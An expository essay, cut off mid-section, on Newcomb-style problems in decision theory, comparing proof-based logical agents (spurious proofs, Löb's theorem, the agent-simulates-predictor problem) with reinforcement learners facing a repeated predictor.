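# Newcomb-style problems in logic and in learning theory, and the analogy between them

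## What is a Newcomb-style problem, and what are its logical and learning versions?

A Newcomb-style problem is a decision problem in which an agent's payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. Philosophers have long used such problems to test rival accounts of rational choice in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The original problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb and was first discussed in print in Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Researchers in logic and in machine learning have since restated it using their own tools, and an agent that does well in one version may not do well in the other.

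In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already examined the agent and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or nothing if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and that the predictor is usually right, but cannot see the prediction.

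| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. But if the predictor is right, the agent ends up in either the top left or the bottom right cell, so one-boxing pays $999,000 more.

How reliable must the predictor be for the second consideration to outweigh the first? Let q be the probability that the prediction is correct, the same for either choice. The expected payoffs, given each choice, are:

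V(one-boxing) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q

V(two-boxing) = (1 − q) × 1,001,000 + q × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

The two expected payoffs are equal when 2,000,000q = 1,001,000, or q = 0.5005, where each choice is worth $500,500. Above that accuracy, which is only slightly better than a coin toss, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that at q = 0.9 one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two prizes. It rises to 0.55 with prizes of 10 and 1, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) use in their experiments in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts this, and several philosophers have worked with predictors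 that are right only 90% of the time.

The calculation is correct only if q is the right probability for this agent, given everything the agent knows. Neal takes an example from Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a philosophy graduate student on a game show faces a predictor with a 99% record. The predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. She knows that nearly all of them take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides. For her, the 99% record no longer implies that she would very probably find the opaque box full if she took only that box. So even in the traditional problem, it matters how the agent learned what it knows about the predictor.

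The expected payoffs above come from evidential decision theory, which rates an act by the outcome one would expect after learning that one had performed it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. The choice cannot change what is in the box, so a causal reasoner uses the same probability p that the box is full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third account, in which the agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor has also evaluated, at least approximately. The paper compares this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one gives 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so does the other, though neither influences the other. An agent that supposes its function returns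 "both boxes" must also suppose that the predictor got the same answer and left the box empty, so it takes one box. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* traces the whole dispute to one term in the expected-utility formula, the probability of an outcome "given" an act.

Evidential and functional decision theory agree here but disagree when a correlation involves no prediction. Suppose a lesion causes both a fondness for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner refrains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A causal reasoner smokes, and so does a functional one, since the lesion does not model anyone's decision. Defenders of two-boxing argue that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted act, regardless of how the agent chooses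 it, and that any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

### One encounter between two programs

Neal lists conditions for a case to count as the standard problem, including that the participants are human and that only a single play matters. The logical version drops the human condition, and the learning version drops the single-play condition.

In the logical version, the agent is a program, A, that meets the predictor, another program, P, once. P might search for a proof that A returns "one box" and fill the opaque box only if it finds one. A might search for proofs of statements such as "if A returns 'one box', the payoff is $1,000,000", then return the act with the highest payoff it has proved. Arbital describes this approach as proof-based decision theory, in which the agent takes an act as a premise and derives what follows. Whether P is right about A is a mathematical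 fact about the text of the two programs rather than a statistic about past participants.

A starts with P's source code, which is part of the problem statement, and works out the rest by deduction or computation. In a comment on abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), *Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant gives the simple case of an agent whose twin has exactly the same source code and faces the same choice. The agent can prove that the two will act alike without ever having observed the twin. A powerful enough agent may even be able to work out the prediction before it chooses, a case called agent simulates predictor (ASP).

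### Many rounds for an ignorant agent

In the learning version, the agent plays a long series of rounds. In each round, the predictor predicts the agent's choice and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, then the agent chooses and sees its payoff. At the start, the agent does not know how the money gets into the box or that a predictor is involved. It learns about the predictor from its record of choices and payoffs.

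This version addresses an objection that Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a learning-theoretic approach to AI alignment, raised in the comments on Finnveden (2019), *Formalising decision theory is hard*. The traditional agent acts on the assumption that the predictor behaves in a certain way, and Kosoy asks, "where did the assumption come from?" Kosoy argues that realistic agents have to learn everything they know, and that learning normally takes a sequence of events.

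Experience supports weaker conclusions than source code does. Suppose the agent two-boxes in rounds 1 and 2 and gets $1,000 each time, then one-boxes in rounds 3 and 4 and gets $1,000,000 each time. These results fit the guess that one-boxing brings the million, but they fit equally well with the guess that the box was going to be full in rounds 3 and 4 whatever the agent did. The agent must vary its behaviour for longer to tell these guesses apart. Repetition also introduces a motive that the original problem excluded, since one-boxing today may lead to a favourable prediction tomorrow. Neal rules out such motives by definition.

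A Newcomb-style problem described in machine-learning terms is not necessarily the learning version. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, but they gave it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. It chose the best strategy at every accuracy they tried.

### Proof and logical uncertainty

The logical version requires a precise notion of proof. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a proof is a finite list of steps that a computer can check. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a formal system for the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the successor S(x) of each number x, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction means that if zero has a property, and the property always passes from a number to its successor, then every number has it. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x +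 y). PA can use these to prove that 2 + 1 = 3, since 1 is S(0) and 2 + S(0) = S(2 + 0) = S(2) = 3. Since numbers can encode programs, PA can also prove things about programs. If a program halts and returns "one box", PA can prove that it does, and the proof is essentially a transcript of the run.

ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) starts from axioms about sets and is strong enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. It proves every theorem of PA and more. For example, it proves that PA never leads to a contradiction, which PA itself cannot prove unless it is contradictory. An agent that reasons in ZFC can therefore settle some questions about a PA-based predictor that the predictor cannot, which will matter for ASP.

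Finding a proof takes time, and an agent may have to act before it finds one. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what a known computation or set of axioms implies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer that outputs whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who knows the program can still be unsure of the output until they do the calculation, even though they need no further observations of the outside world. Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. It requires that a statement be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true claim about the digits of π, so an ideal reasoner would have to be certain of all those claims from the start.

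A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and improves them over time, so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit it without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's current price is the probability assigned to the sentence. If the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for ever larger n, a trader could keep selling these shares and gain around 20 cents on each on average, since about one digit in ten is a 7. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way forever, so its prices for late digits settle near 10 cents (assuming that no efficient method predicts those digits). It can also price the sentence "program A returns 'one box'" long before it could run A, which makes it a natural candidate for a predictor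 with limited computing power. Its guarantees are weak in practice because they hold in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The algorithm also only assigns probabilities and doesn't make decisions.

### Reward, delay and regret

The learning version uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent picks an action, receives an observation and updates its internal state. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A simple example is a machine with two levers, where one lever pays $1 with probability 0.3 and the other pays $1 with probability 0.7. The agent does not know which is which, so it has to try both and then mostly pull the one that has paid more often.

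When rewards arrive over many rounds, an agent can compare early and late ones by using a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every round of delay, so rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … have the total value r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.5, a million dollars ten rounds away is worth about $977 now, less than the $1,000 in the transparent box. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about $904,000. An agent with a low γ may therefore have no reason to use even one round to find out how the predictor works. In the thread under Finnveden's post, Kosoy concentrates on what happens as γ approaches 1, because otherwise an agent that starts out ignorant has no time to learn.

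Regret measures how well an agent learned, as the gap between what it earned and what a chosen comparison strategy would have earned. On the two levers, an agent that pulls the worse one ten times has an expected regret of $4 against always pulling the better one. In Newcomb's problem, regret depends on whether the comparison lets the contents of the boxes change with the strategy. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that two-boxes for 20 rounds earns $20,000. An agent that always one-boxed would have earned $20,000,000, so the two-boxer's regret is $19,980,000. If the contents of every box are instead held fixed, the two-boxer has no regret, and the agent that always one-boxed has a regret of $1,000 a round. The disagreement over whether to compare payoffs within the columns of the table or along its diagonal therefore becomes a disagreement over how to define regret.

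The last of these tools is an assumption called realizability, which holds when the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Many guarantees for learning agents depend on it, and predictors make it hard to satisfy. For example, an agent might consider only two hypotheses, "the opaque box is always full" and "the opaque box is always empty". Under both, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so the agent two-boxes. A perfect predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty every time, so the agent becomes more certain of the second hypothesis. That hypothesis is false, since one-boxing would have found the million, but the agent never one-boxes and so never sees the evidence. Adding the right hypothesis would fix this agent's problem, but in general an environment that contains a good model of the agent may be too complex for the agent to represent in full. Aryal and colleagues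 regard this as the normal condition of an agent in the real world.

A logical inductor learns from a stream of proven theorems, much as a reinforcement learner learns from a stream of rewards, so the two versions of Newcomb's problem may have more in common than their different starting points suggest. In the 2019 exchange, Kosoy objected to the requirement that a decision theory must solve the logical version to count as adequate. Demski was willing to drop the requirement, but thought it notable that one can build matching problems in both settings. It remains to explain why one would drop the requirement when the logical version states the problem so exactly, and why one would still compare the two versions after dropping it.

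## How does the logical version work, and why can a stronger agent do worse?

In the logical version, Newcomb's problem is a short program. Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, wrote one in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. His program runs the agent once to decide what goes into the opaque box and again to see which boxes the agent takes. The prediction is never wrong because it comes from running the same agent. The agent's output, A, is 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and U is the payoff. If A = 1, then U = 1,000,000. If A = 2, then U = 1,000.

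The agent can read this program, including the copies of itself inside it. It is a proof-based agent, which searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if A = a, then U = u". The proofs for A = 1 and A = 2 are both short. If A = 1, we can replace each run of the agent in the program with 1, and the program returns 1,000,000. If A = 2, the same method gives 1,000. So the agent one-boxes. Benson-Tilsen (2014) treats Slepnev's agent as a precise model of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the output that would be best for its program to return everywhere that program runs.

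### Proofs about actions the agent does not take

In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. For an agent that two-boxes, "if A = 1, then U = 0" and "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000,000" are therefore both true. A proof of either statement can be valid without showing what one-boxing would have brought. Such proofs are called spurious proofs.

An agent that acts on a spurious proof can make the statement it proves true. For Slepnev's program, let S be the statement "if A = 2, then U = 1,000, and if A = 1, then U = 0". An agent that acts on a proof of S will two-box, since $1,000 is more than nothing. S is then true, because two-boxing does yield $1,000 and the second half of S holds whenever A is not 1.

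That is enough for a proof of S to exist, by Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA also proves S. If any proof of S is sure to reach the agent and persuade it, then PA can verify that S is true if it is provable, and so S is provable by the theorem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that fails in this way. The agent checks a proof it receives from outside and takes the recommended action if the proof is valid, so a malicious supplier can steer it with a valid proof. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

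One defence against spurious proofs is for the agent to search for proofs of the highest payoffs first and act on the first one it finds. Acting makes the "if" part of the proved statement true, so the agent must receive the proved payoff unless its axioms are false. A spurious proof that the other action has a low payoff never influences its choice.

But this agent can still pass up a better action. Suppose that action 2 always pays $5, while action 1 pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays $0. Action 1 looks best, since PA cannot prove that the agent won't take an action that it does take. To choose action 1, though, an agent that searches all PA proofs would need a proof that action 1 pays $10, which amounts to a proof of "if PA proves that A is not 1, then A is not 1". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that A is not 1. (A proof that action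 1 pays $5 would have the same consequence, since action 1 never pays $5.) So the agent could take action 1 only if PA proved that it doesn't, which would make PA contradictory. A contradictory PA proves everything, so action 1 would then pay $0. The agent finds no acceptable proof in favour of action 1 and takes the $5, in effect judging action 1 by what would happen if PA were contradictory.

### From Drescher's problem to Slepnev's model

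In Slepnev's first program, the agent has to assume an action before it can work out what is in the box. In April 2010, Gary Drescher described the original ASP problem, in which the agent can work this out without assuming anything about its own action. He had distilled it from Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Wei Dai and others had already discussed. The predictor relies on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, rather than running the agent in detail. The agent runs UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

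The agent simulates the predictor and learns the prediction, so it assigns that prediction a probability of 1. Conditioning cannot change a probability of 1, so the agent expects the same contents in the box whether it supposes that it one-boxes or that it two-boxes. Two-boxing therefore looks $1,000 better. The predictor can follow this reasoning without doing the simulation, so it concludes that the agent will two-box and leaves the box empty. The agent's simulation accurately shows this prediction, which is correct because the agent does two-box. As Drescher points out, the agent would have been better off with a decision theory that one-boxes here and that the predictor can tell one-boxes.

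The prediction depends on how the agent's program works, and a different program would have led to a different prediction. But the simulation has only one result, and this agent treats that result as given when it compares its two actions. The story therefore doesn't contradict itself, though one reader complained that it makes the predictor respond to the agent in one half and ignore it in the other.

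Slepnev gave a formal model in 2011. The agent generates all proofs up to length M and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor generates all proofs up to a much smaller length N and fills the box according to what it can prove about the agent. Unlike the agent, the predictor also has an axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent.

With these tools the predictor can reason as follows. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box contains X dollars, for some X that the predictor has not yet determined. The agent will therefore also find proofs that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000. Suppose it one-boxes. Then it must have found another proof that one-boxing pays more than X + 1,000. Because the agent actually one-boxes in this case, the two proofs give different values for the same payoff, and the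 agent's proof system is inconsistent. The extra axiom rules this out. So the predictor concludes that the agent two-boxes, and leaves the box empty. It can reach this conclusion without first working out X, which is its own output.

A reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than N leaves it with only $1,000. The agent could find such a proof but couldn't act on it, because its rule is to compare the payoffs it has proved for each action, and "long proofs cost me money" does not assign a payoff to an action. The agent would get the million if it found the long proofs and then ignored them, but the rule has no step for ignoring a proof. The reader then suggested letting a proof use its own length as a premise, so that the agent could see that a short proof led to $1,000,000 and a long one to $1,000. Slepnev answered that he would like a decision theory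 to do such things automatically when needed, and that the one he had formalized didn't.

An agent can do worse with more computing time. Suppose that the predictor has time T₁, reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. An agent that reasons in PA and stops after a much shorter time T₀ can argue that if it one-boxes, the transcript of its run is a short proof that it does. The predictor has time to find that proof, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff and one-boxes. If the agent keeps the same axioms and decision rule but has a time T₂ much longer than T₁, it can work out what the predictor did. It then finds that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so it two-boxes and gets only $1,000 because the predictor has left the box empty.

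The powerful agent could avoid this problem by stopping early only when that earns more, but to make that choice by proof, it would have to reach a point in its search that meets two conditions. The point must be early enough that the predictor could still prove what the agent does if it acted at once. It must also be late enough for the agent to have established that the predictor reaches no false conclusions in the time it has, because otherwise the agent can't rule out getting the money from both boxes by waiting. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that any point meets both conditions.

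### LaVictoire's two cases

Slepnev's predictor has less time than the agent but stronger axioms. Patrick LaVictoire separated these two possible causes of the trouble with a pair of cases that differ only in which party has which advantage. In each case, one party searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the other searches all PA proofs. Because there are infinitely many PA proofs, searching them all generally requires an imaginary device called a halting oracle.

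| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The agent follows the same algorithm in both cases:

1. Look for a proof that one of the actions leads to $1,001,000. On finding one, take that action and stop.
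2. Otherwise do the same for $1,000,000, then for $1,000, then for $0.
3. If every search fails, take both boxes.

The predictor, P, looks for a proof that A = 1 or a proof that A = 2. It stops at the first one it finds and fills or empties the box accordingly. If it finds neither, it leaves the box empty. (A reader had criticized Slepnev's model for not covering this last possibility.)

Both cases rely on one lemma about programs that return 1 or 2. If ZFC has a short proof that such a program finishes within N steps, then ZFC has an equally short proof that *the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1*. "Short" here means a length of about log N, roughly the number of digits in N.

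If PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves about numbers is true. Conversely, if the program returns 1, it does so in finitely many steps, and writing out those steps gives a proof in PA. One reader remarked that this proof is longer than LaVictoire had suggested. Each line may have to record the program's whole memory, which can reach about k symbols after k steps, so the obvious proof for an N-step run takes on the order of N² symbols. The length doesn't affect the results, because the search through PA's proofs has no length limit and ZFC only has to prove that such a proof exists.

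**The agent trusts the predictor.** In this case the agent is the limited program, so the lemma applies to A. ZFC proves that A = 1 if and only if PA proves that A = 1, and the predictor fills the box exactly when it finds that PA proof. The agent can therefore prove two statements:

- If A = 1, the box is full and U = 1,000,000.
- If A = 2, the box is empty and U = 1,000.

The agent first looks for a way to get $1,001,000. If it found a proof that two-boxing pays that much, it would two-box at once, and ZFC would prove both that the payoff is $1,001,000 and that it is $1,000. This can't happen if ZFC is consistent, and the same argument rules out a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent then looks for a way to get $1,000,000. For the same reason, it can't find a proof that two-boxing pays this, but it does find one for one-boxing, so it one-boxes. Its run was finite, so PA proves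 that A = 1, and the predictor finds the proof and fills the box.

**The agent simulates the predictor.** Now the predictor is the limited program, and the lemma applies to P. Write P = 1 if it fills the box and P = 2 if it leaves the box empty. Whichever it does, PA can prove it by writing out the predictor's run, and the agent searches all PA proofs. The predictor, reasoning in ZFC, considers both possibilities:

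- Suppose P = 1. Then PA proves that P = 1, and so it proves that if A = 2, then U = 1,001,000. It does not prove that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, since the agent would then one-box and get only $1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false. The agent's first search succeeds for two-boxing, so A = 2.
- Suppose P = 2. Then PA proves that P = 2, and so it proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $0. It proves no higher payoff for either action, again because the agent would act on the proof and PA would turn out to be wrong. The agent gets as far as $1,000 and takes both boxes, so A = 2.

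In both cases A = 2. The whole argument is short in ZFC, so the predictor finds it within its limit and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The agent does worse in the second case because PA proves "P = 2" with no assumption about A. The agent can use that statement whether it assumes A = 1 or A = 2, so the box is empty under both assumptions. It therefore compares payoffs within one column of the Newcomb table, as a causal reasoner does, although its algorithm doesn't involve causes. In the first case, the agent has no separate proof of what the predictor does. It has only the statement that the box is full if and only if A = 1, so the contents of the box change with the assumed action and the agent compares payoffs along the diagonal.

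Stronger axioms therefore helped the agent, while more search hurt it. "Stronger" can mean either logical strength or proof length here, and the agent and the predictor rank in opposite orders on the two.

### Is two-boxing a mistake in this case?

One objection is that the second agent is right to two-box. It has worked out that the predictor left the opaque box empty. If it took only that box, it would get nothing, and the predictor's ZFC proof that A = 2 would have a false conclusion. We may be confident that ZFC doesn't prove false things like this, but the agent can't prove it, because it reasons in PA, and PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. As far as its axioms go, one-boxing could lose it $1,000 and show that the predictor is faulty. The same is true of Slepnev's model, where only the predictor has an axiom about the other party's consistency.

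Giving the agent a matching axiom, which states that the predictor's system is consistent, would make both systems inconsistent, as noticed by another reader of Slepnev's model who thought the predictor's advantage might be unfair. Each system could prove its own consistency by way of the other, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Whether ASP is a fair problem is a separate dispute, and LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists a post by Chris Leong on that question.

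The objection explains well why the agent can't justify one-boxing, but it is less convincing as a defence of the result. The agent that stopped after time T₀ couldn't prove the predictor's axioms consistent either, and it still got the million, because it only needed the predictor to find one particular proof. Not knowing whether the axioms are consistent matters only once the agent has searched long enough to know what is in the box.

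The second agent two-boxes, so "if A = 1, then U = 0" and "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" are both true simply because A is not 1. Oddly, PA proves the first but not the second, though an even-handed proof system would perhaps prove both or neither. A decision-maker wants to know what would happen if it one-boxed, and the second statement is the one that fits that question, because this predictor would have filled the box for a program that reliably one-boxed. The agent's proofs are valid, but they don't address that question.

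### Two attempted repairs

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which LaVictoire wrote up from an idea of Jessica Taylor's, removes the length limits, so the ZFC side has an unlimited search too. The PA side then needs something stronger to work out what the ZFC side does, because no finite transcript can show that an infinite search found no proof of a statement.

The extra strength comes from Π₁ statements, which have the form "every number has property P", where a finite calculation can check whether a given number has P. "PA never proves a contradiction" is an example, because it means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. PA+Π₁ is PA with every true Π₁ statement added as an axiom. No ordinary program could list those axioms, but one can think of the system as PA with access to a halting oracle. Searching all of its proofs takes an oracle one level higher,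 hence the title.

A new lemma replaces the old one and covers any statement built from Π₁ statements with "and", "or" and "not", including statements about what the ZFC side does. For any such statement, ZFC proves that it is true if and only if PA+Π₁ proves it. One direction again uses soundness, since ZFC proves that everything PA+Π₁ proves is true. For the other direction, a true statement of this kind is logically equivalent to a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which joins Π₁ statements and denials of Π₁ statements with "and". At least one alternative must be true. Its Π₁ statements are then true, so they are axioms of PA+Π₁. Each denial means that some number lacks the property in question, and PA can prove this by checking that number.

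The two cases then come out as before. An agent with ZFC one-boxes against a predictor with PA+Π₁, and an agent with PA+Π₁ two-boxes against a predictor with ZFC and finds the box empty. This version doesn't fix the failure, but it helps diagnose it. The failure occurs even when neither the agent nor the predictor has a length limit, so a badly chosen limit can't be the cause.

In the other proposal, the agent assigns probabilities to logical statements instead of requiring proofs, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking it. This addresses the consistency objection, because an agent that can't prove the predictor's axioms consistent can still consider them very probably consistent. It can therefore expect that if it one-boxes, the predictor will have foreseen it.

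The weak point is what the agent believes conditional on two-boxing. Suppose it is nearly certain that it will one-box and that the predictor's axioms are consistent. It then asks what would be true if it two-boxed after all. One explanation is that it made a blunder, in which case the predictor foresaw the blunder and the box is empty. The other is that the predictor's axioms are contradictory. A contradictory system proves everything, including "A = 1", so a predictor that looks for that proof first would fill the box whatever the agent did, and two-boxing would pay $1,001,000. Let e be the probability of the second explanation, given that the agent two-boxes. Two-boxing is then worth

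1,000(1 − e) + 1,001,000e = 1,000 + 1,000,000e

which is more than $1,000,000 when e is above 0.999. One-boxing can never pay more than $1,000,000, so above that point the agent two-boxes.

Even if both explanations are very unlikely, e can be this high, because it depends only on their relative probabilities. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of one in a million to two-boxing because the predictor's axioms are contradictory. Then e exceeds 0.999 if the agent thinks a blunder is less likely than about one in a billion. The more the agent trusts itself not to blunder, the more it takes two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms are contradictory, and the better two-boxing looks. The proposal's designer had no proof that the agent one-boxes, and conceded that it seemed to behave reasonably only if it did not trust itself too much. This is a serious drawback, because an agent that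 makes a series of decisions has to rely on its own later choices when it plans.

The designer also considered a variant in which the agent can't avoid simulating the predictor, because it has to output the simulation along with its choice of boxes. The agent would then have to split its output into parts and settle the choice of boxes early enough for the predictor to follow. That requires a further modification, and the agent's need to prove that it will later output a correct simulation brings back the question of self-trust. The designer wanted to replace the conditional expectation with something closer to a true counterfactual, a value for what would happen if the agent acted differently, but he had no coherent way to specify one. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gets ASP right by letting a logical inductor choose a policy early, before it knows enough to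 work out the prediction, though Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick".

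## What does an agent learn when Newcomb's problem is repeated?

The agents in the logical version failed because they proved too much before acting. A learner that proves nothing and only records what each choice has paid can't fail that way. Whether it learns to one-box in the repeated problem depends on what the predictor knows about the agent in each round. In the thread under Finnveden's post, Kosoy claims that every reinforcement learning algorithm ends up one-boxing because that choice pays more, but this is true only for some predictors.

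### A learner with two estimates

The simplest agent to test is an action-value learner, which keeps one estimate of the payoff for each action. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the payoff it received:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × payoff

The number α is the learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate but occasionally explores by trying the other. Its program does not refer to a predictor. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) similarly models deep-sea robots in a Newcomb-like problem as players of a two-lever machine who do not know the problem's structure in advance.

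Suppose that the predictor always knows which action the agent will actually take. Let α be 0.5, and let both estimates start at zero.

| Round | Choice | Payoff | Estimate for one-boxing | Estimate for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $500 |
| 2 | Both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $750 |
| 3 | One box (exploring) | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $750 |
| 4 | One box | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | $750 |
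| 5 | One box | $1,000,000 | $875,000 | $750 |
| 6 | Both boxes (exploring) | $1,000 | $875,000 | $875 |
| 7 | One box | $1,000,000 | $937,500 | $875 |

The estimates approach $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes except when it explores. If the predictor is right about the actual choice only 90% of the time, the long-run averages match the evidential reasoner's $900,000 and $101,000, and one-boxing still pays far more. The agent doesn't need to care about later rounds, since one-boxing pays more in the round when the agent does it. Demski agrees that with a perfect predictor, learning theory gets one-boxing however steeply the agent discounts the future.

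Kosoy finds the result striking because a reinforcement learner looks like a causal reasoner. Its model of the world has links from its past actions to its observations, but none into the actions, which it sets as it likes. A causal reasoner with such a model ought to two-box. The learner doesn't, because it draws its links from past payoffs rather than from physics. According to Kosoy, it comes to believe that taking the one box makes the money appear. Finnveden replied that reinforcement learning without an explicit world model finds the evidential policy in most or all situations, and that he did not see why it should look causal at all.

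An agent that is given a model of its environment behaves differently, even over many steps. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives its agents a causal graph of the environment and lets them plan. In one example, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. The causal agent signs if the offer comes before the prediction, because the fine makes one-boxing its best choice and the predictor will foresee this. The evidential agent doesn't sign, because it expects to one-box anyway. Neither agent learns how the money gets into the box, because the graph already specifies it.

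The agent's belief that its choice produces the money is physically false, but it isn't careless. When the agent explores by tossing a coin, it runs a randomized trial on itself. If patients' recoveries kept matching the coin tosses that decided their treatment, we would normally conclude that the treatment worked. Here the match persists because the predictor knows how the coin will land, and the data would be quite different if it didn't.

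### A predictor that knows only the odds

Let p be the probability with which the agent one-boxes. Neal describes a predictor, due to Scott Aaronson, that works out p and then fills the opaque box with probability p. It knows the agent's policy exactly, but not the outcome of the agent's coin toss. Once p is fixed, the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the coin selects, so the average payoffs are

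one-boxing: 1,000,000p

two-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more at every value of p. The average over all rounds, however, depends mostly on p itself:

p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000 + 999,000p

| p | Average when one-boxing | Average when two-boxing | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
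| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |

The best policy is p = 1, which earns $1,000,000 a round. But an action-value learner compares the two middle columns within a row, and two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 in every row. If it responds by lowering p a little each time, it moves down the table to the bottom row, where it earns $1,000 a round.

With the traditional prizes, this drift would be extremely slow. At p = 0.5, the contents of the opaque box are always $500,000 above or below their average, so the agent would have to take each action about two million times before the $1,000 gap was twice the typical sampling error. If the opaque box held 10 or nothing and the transparent box held 5, the agent would need to take each action only eight times.

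An example from Neal helps explain how an accurate predictor can leave no trace in the agent's records. Suppose that half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart, and predicts each group's likelier choice, is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the box is full, whichever choice they then make at random. For that participant, the prediction is certain to be right if they one-box and wrong if they two-box. We can see the predictor's skill by comparing people with different policies, but a single learner with a steady policy never makes that comparison.

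Nozick's original rule for participants who randomize would be even harder on a learner. Neal reports that Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the participant to choose at random. An agent that explores by tossing coins would find the box empty every time, learn that one-boxing pays nothing, and never discover that it could have had the million by one-boxing without randomizing. Neal thinks the rule is unmotivated because people commonly randomize in games.

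### What an action-value learner can settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) formalises the drift towards two-boxing as a theorem. The usual model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, in which the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The paper lets these probabilities depend on the agent's policy as well, and calls the result a Newcomblike decision process. Its motivating example is a careful self-driving car that experiments with aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days those are, so they treat the car the same every day. Once drivers learn that cars of this type rarely take risks, they may cut these cars off more often, and the travel times measured in the experiment would no longer apply.

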